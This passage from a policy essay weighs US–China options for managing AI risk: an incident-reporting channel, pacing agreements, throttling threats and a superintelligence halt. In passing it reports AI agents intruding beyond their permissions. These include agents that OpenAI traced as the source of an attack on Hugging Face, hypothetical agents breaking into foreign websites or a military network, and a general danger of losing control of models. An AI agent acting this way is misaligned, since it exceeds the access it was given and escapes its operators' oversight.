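Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country would be a likely reason to use the channel. He thinks each government would first have to set up a mandatory reporting system, so that its own AI companies tell it when something goes seriously wrong. The two sides would also have to settle how bad an incident must be before one informs the other, and choose technical experts to deal with these messages. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution added that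 an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

The reporting system matters because a warning is much more believable if it arrives early. Take the earlier example of AI agents in a Chinese military network during a crisis over Taiwan, when an ordered attack is 20 times as likely as an accident. Suppose Washington reports the agents before Beijing has found them and explains how to remove them. A government might send such a message after 80 percent of accidents, but after only 1 percent of the attacks it had ordered, because the message would ruin the attack. The chance that the break-in was an accident is then

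(1 × 0.8) / (1 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.01) = 80 percent.

If Washington waits until Beijing complains, a guilty government would be just as likely as an innocent one to call the break-in an accident. The message would then not be evidence either way, so the chance would stay at about 5 percent.

OpenAI needed a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. With delays like that, the channel would usually carry the less believable message. Companies would have to report that their agents were doing something they couldn't yet explain. They would probably raise many false alarms, and some of their reports would reveal secrets about unreleased models. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

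Communication in a crisis also depends on the other side answering the phone. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense ministry declined a call from the American defense secretary. Regular technical exchanges about small incidents would make each side more likely to answer during a large one, and would give each some experience of whether the other told the truth.

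### What pacing would do

An agreement to slow a shift in power might prevent an attack, whereas an incident channel does nothing about the shift. In the earlier example, country A would attack if its chance of winning were about to fall from 60 to 50 percent within one year, but not if an agreement spread the same fall evenly over two years.

An agreed limit on AI development could lengthen the American lead or close it, depending on what is limited. Suppose China is seven months behind, and both countries agree to develop AI at half their present speed. China would then need 14 months to reach today's American level, so the speed limit would double the American lead in time. A ceiling on how capable the models may be would let China catch up, because the United States would reach the ceiling first and stop. The United States therefore has reason to prefer the speed limit, and China the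 ceiling.

### Three proposals for a deal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger of losing control of them. He also thinks pacing can preserve the American lead.

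The evaluators are the most useful part for a future treaty, because they would test whether outsiders can check a company's work without stealing it. But letting Americans inspect an American company is much easier than letting Chinese experts do it. Slowing down before reaching an agreement with China is also a problem. If the United States slowed to half speed while China continued at full speed, a seven-month lead would be gone in 14 months. (It might last longer in practice, since Chinese companies learn a lot from American models.) Washington would therefore have about a year to reach an agreement before it faced pressure to speed up again.

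The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that risks on the scale Amodei describes need rules that extend beyond a coalition of democracies. It calls for the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification before the next major leap in AI. A wider process would look fairer to China, but it would be slow, and the UN can't force either country to admit inspectors.

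*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle Chinese AI to get a mutual deal. The obvious way to do that is to restrict China's access to chips further. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips, so the threat should carry some weight for now. But he also says that China has ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy, because it is trying to build its own supply. Repeated threats would give it more reason to do so.

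A threat to throttle could also make Chinese leaders expect to be weaker every year, which is when a preventive attack is most tempting. The threat would be less dangerous if it came with a believable offer. For China, the offer would have to include some path to equality, but Amodei wants a lead because he doesn't trust an authoritarian government with equality.

Others want to halt superintelligence development altogether. After Shenzhen, the American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. In one respect a halt is fairer to China than pacing, because neither country would have superintelligence and an American lead would matter less. But it would mean giving up many useful kinds of AI, and both governments would have to let inspectors look for hidden projects.

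A cheater has more to gain under a halt than under a slowdown. A secret project that advances at a tenth of the normal speed falls further behind every month if everyone else is openly moving at half speed. If everyone else has stopped, the same project is ahead by six months of normal progress after five years. Supporters of a halt could reply that six months of progress from today's level wouldn't let anyone disarm a nuclear power, so inspectors could miss a small project without disaster. That reply is weaker if the halt begins late, when a small advance might be enough to disarm one.

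| Proposal | What China would have to accept | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pacing plan | Limits on its AI and checks on compliance, probably while staying behind | China has little reason to make second place last longer |
| Salib's threat of throttling | Mutual limits, under threat of harsher restrictions | The threat could speed up China's own chip industry or provoke a confrontation |
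| A halt to superintelligence | No superintelligence for anyone, and inspectors who look for hidden projects | A secret project is worth most when everyone else has stopped |

None of these looks close. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. If he is right, the governments are more likely to agree on reporting incidents and testing models than on limits to what each may build. Each could still protect its own nuclear forces and start developing trustworthy chips without a treaty.
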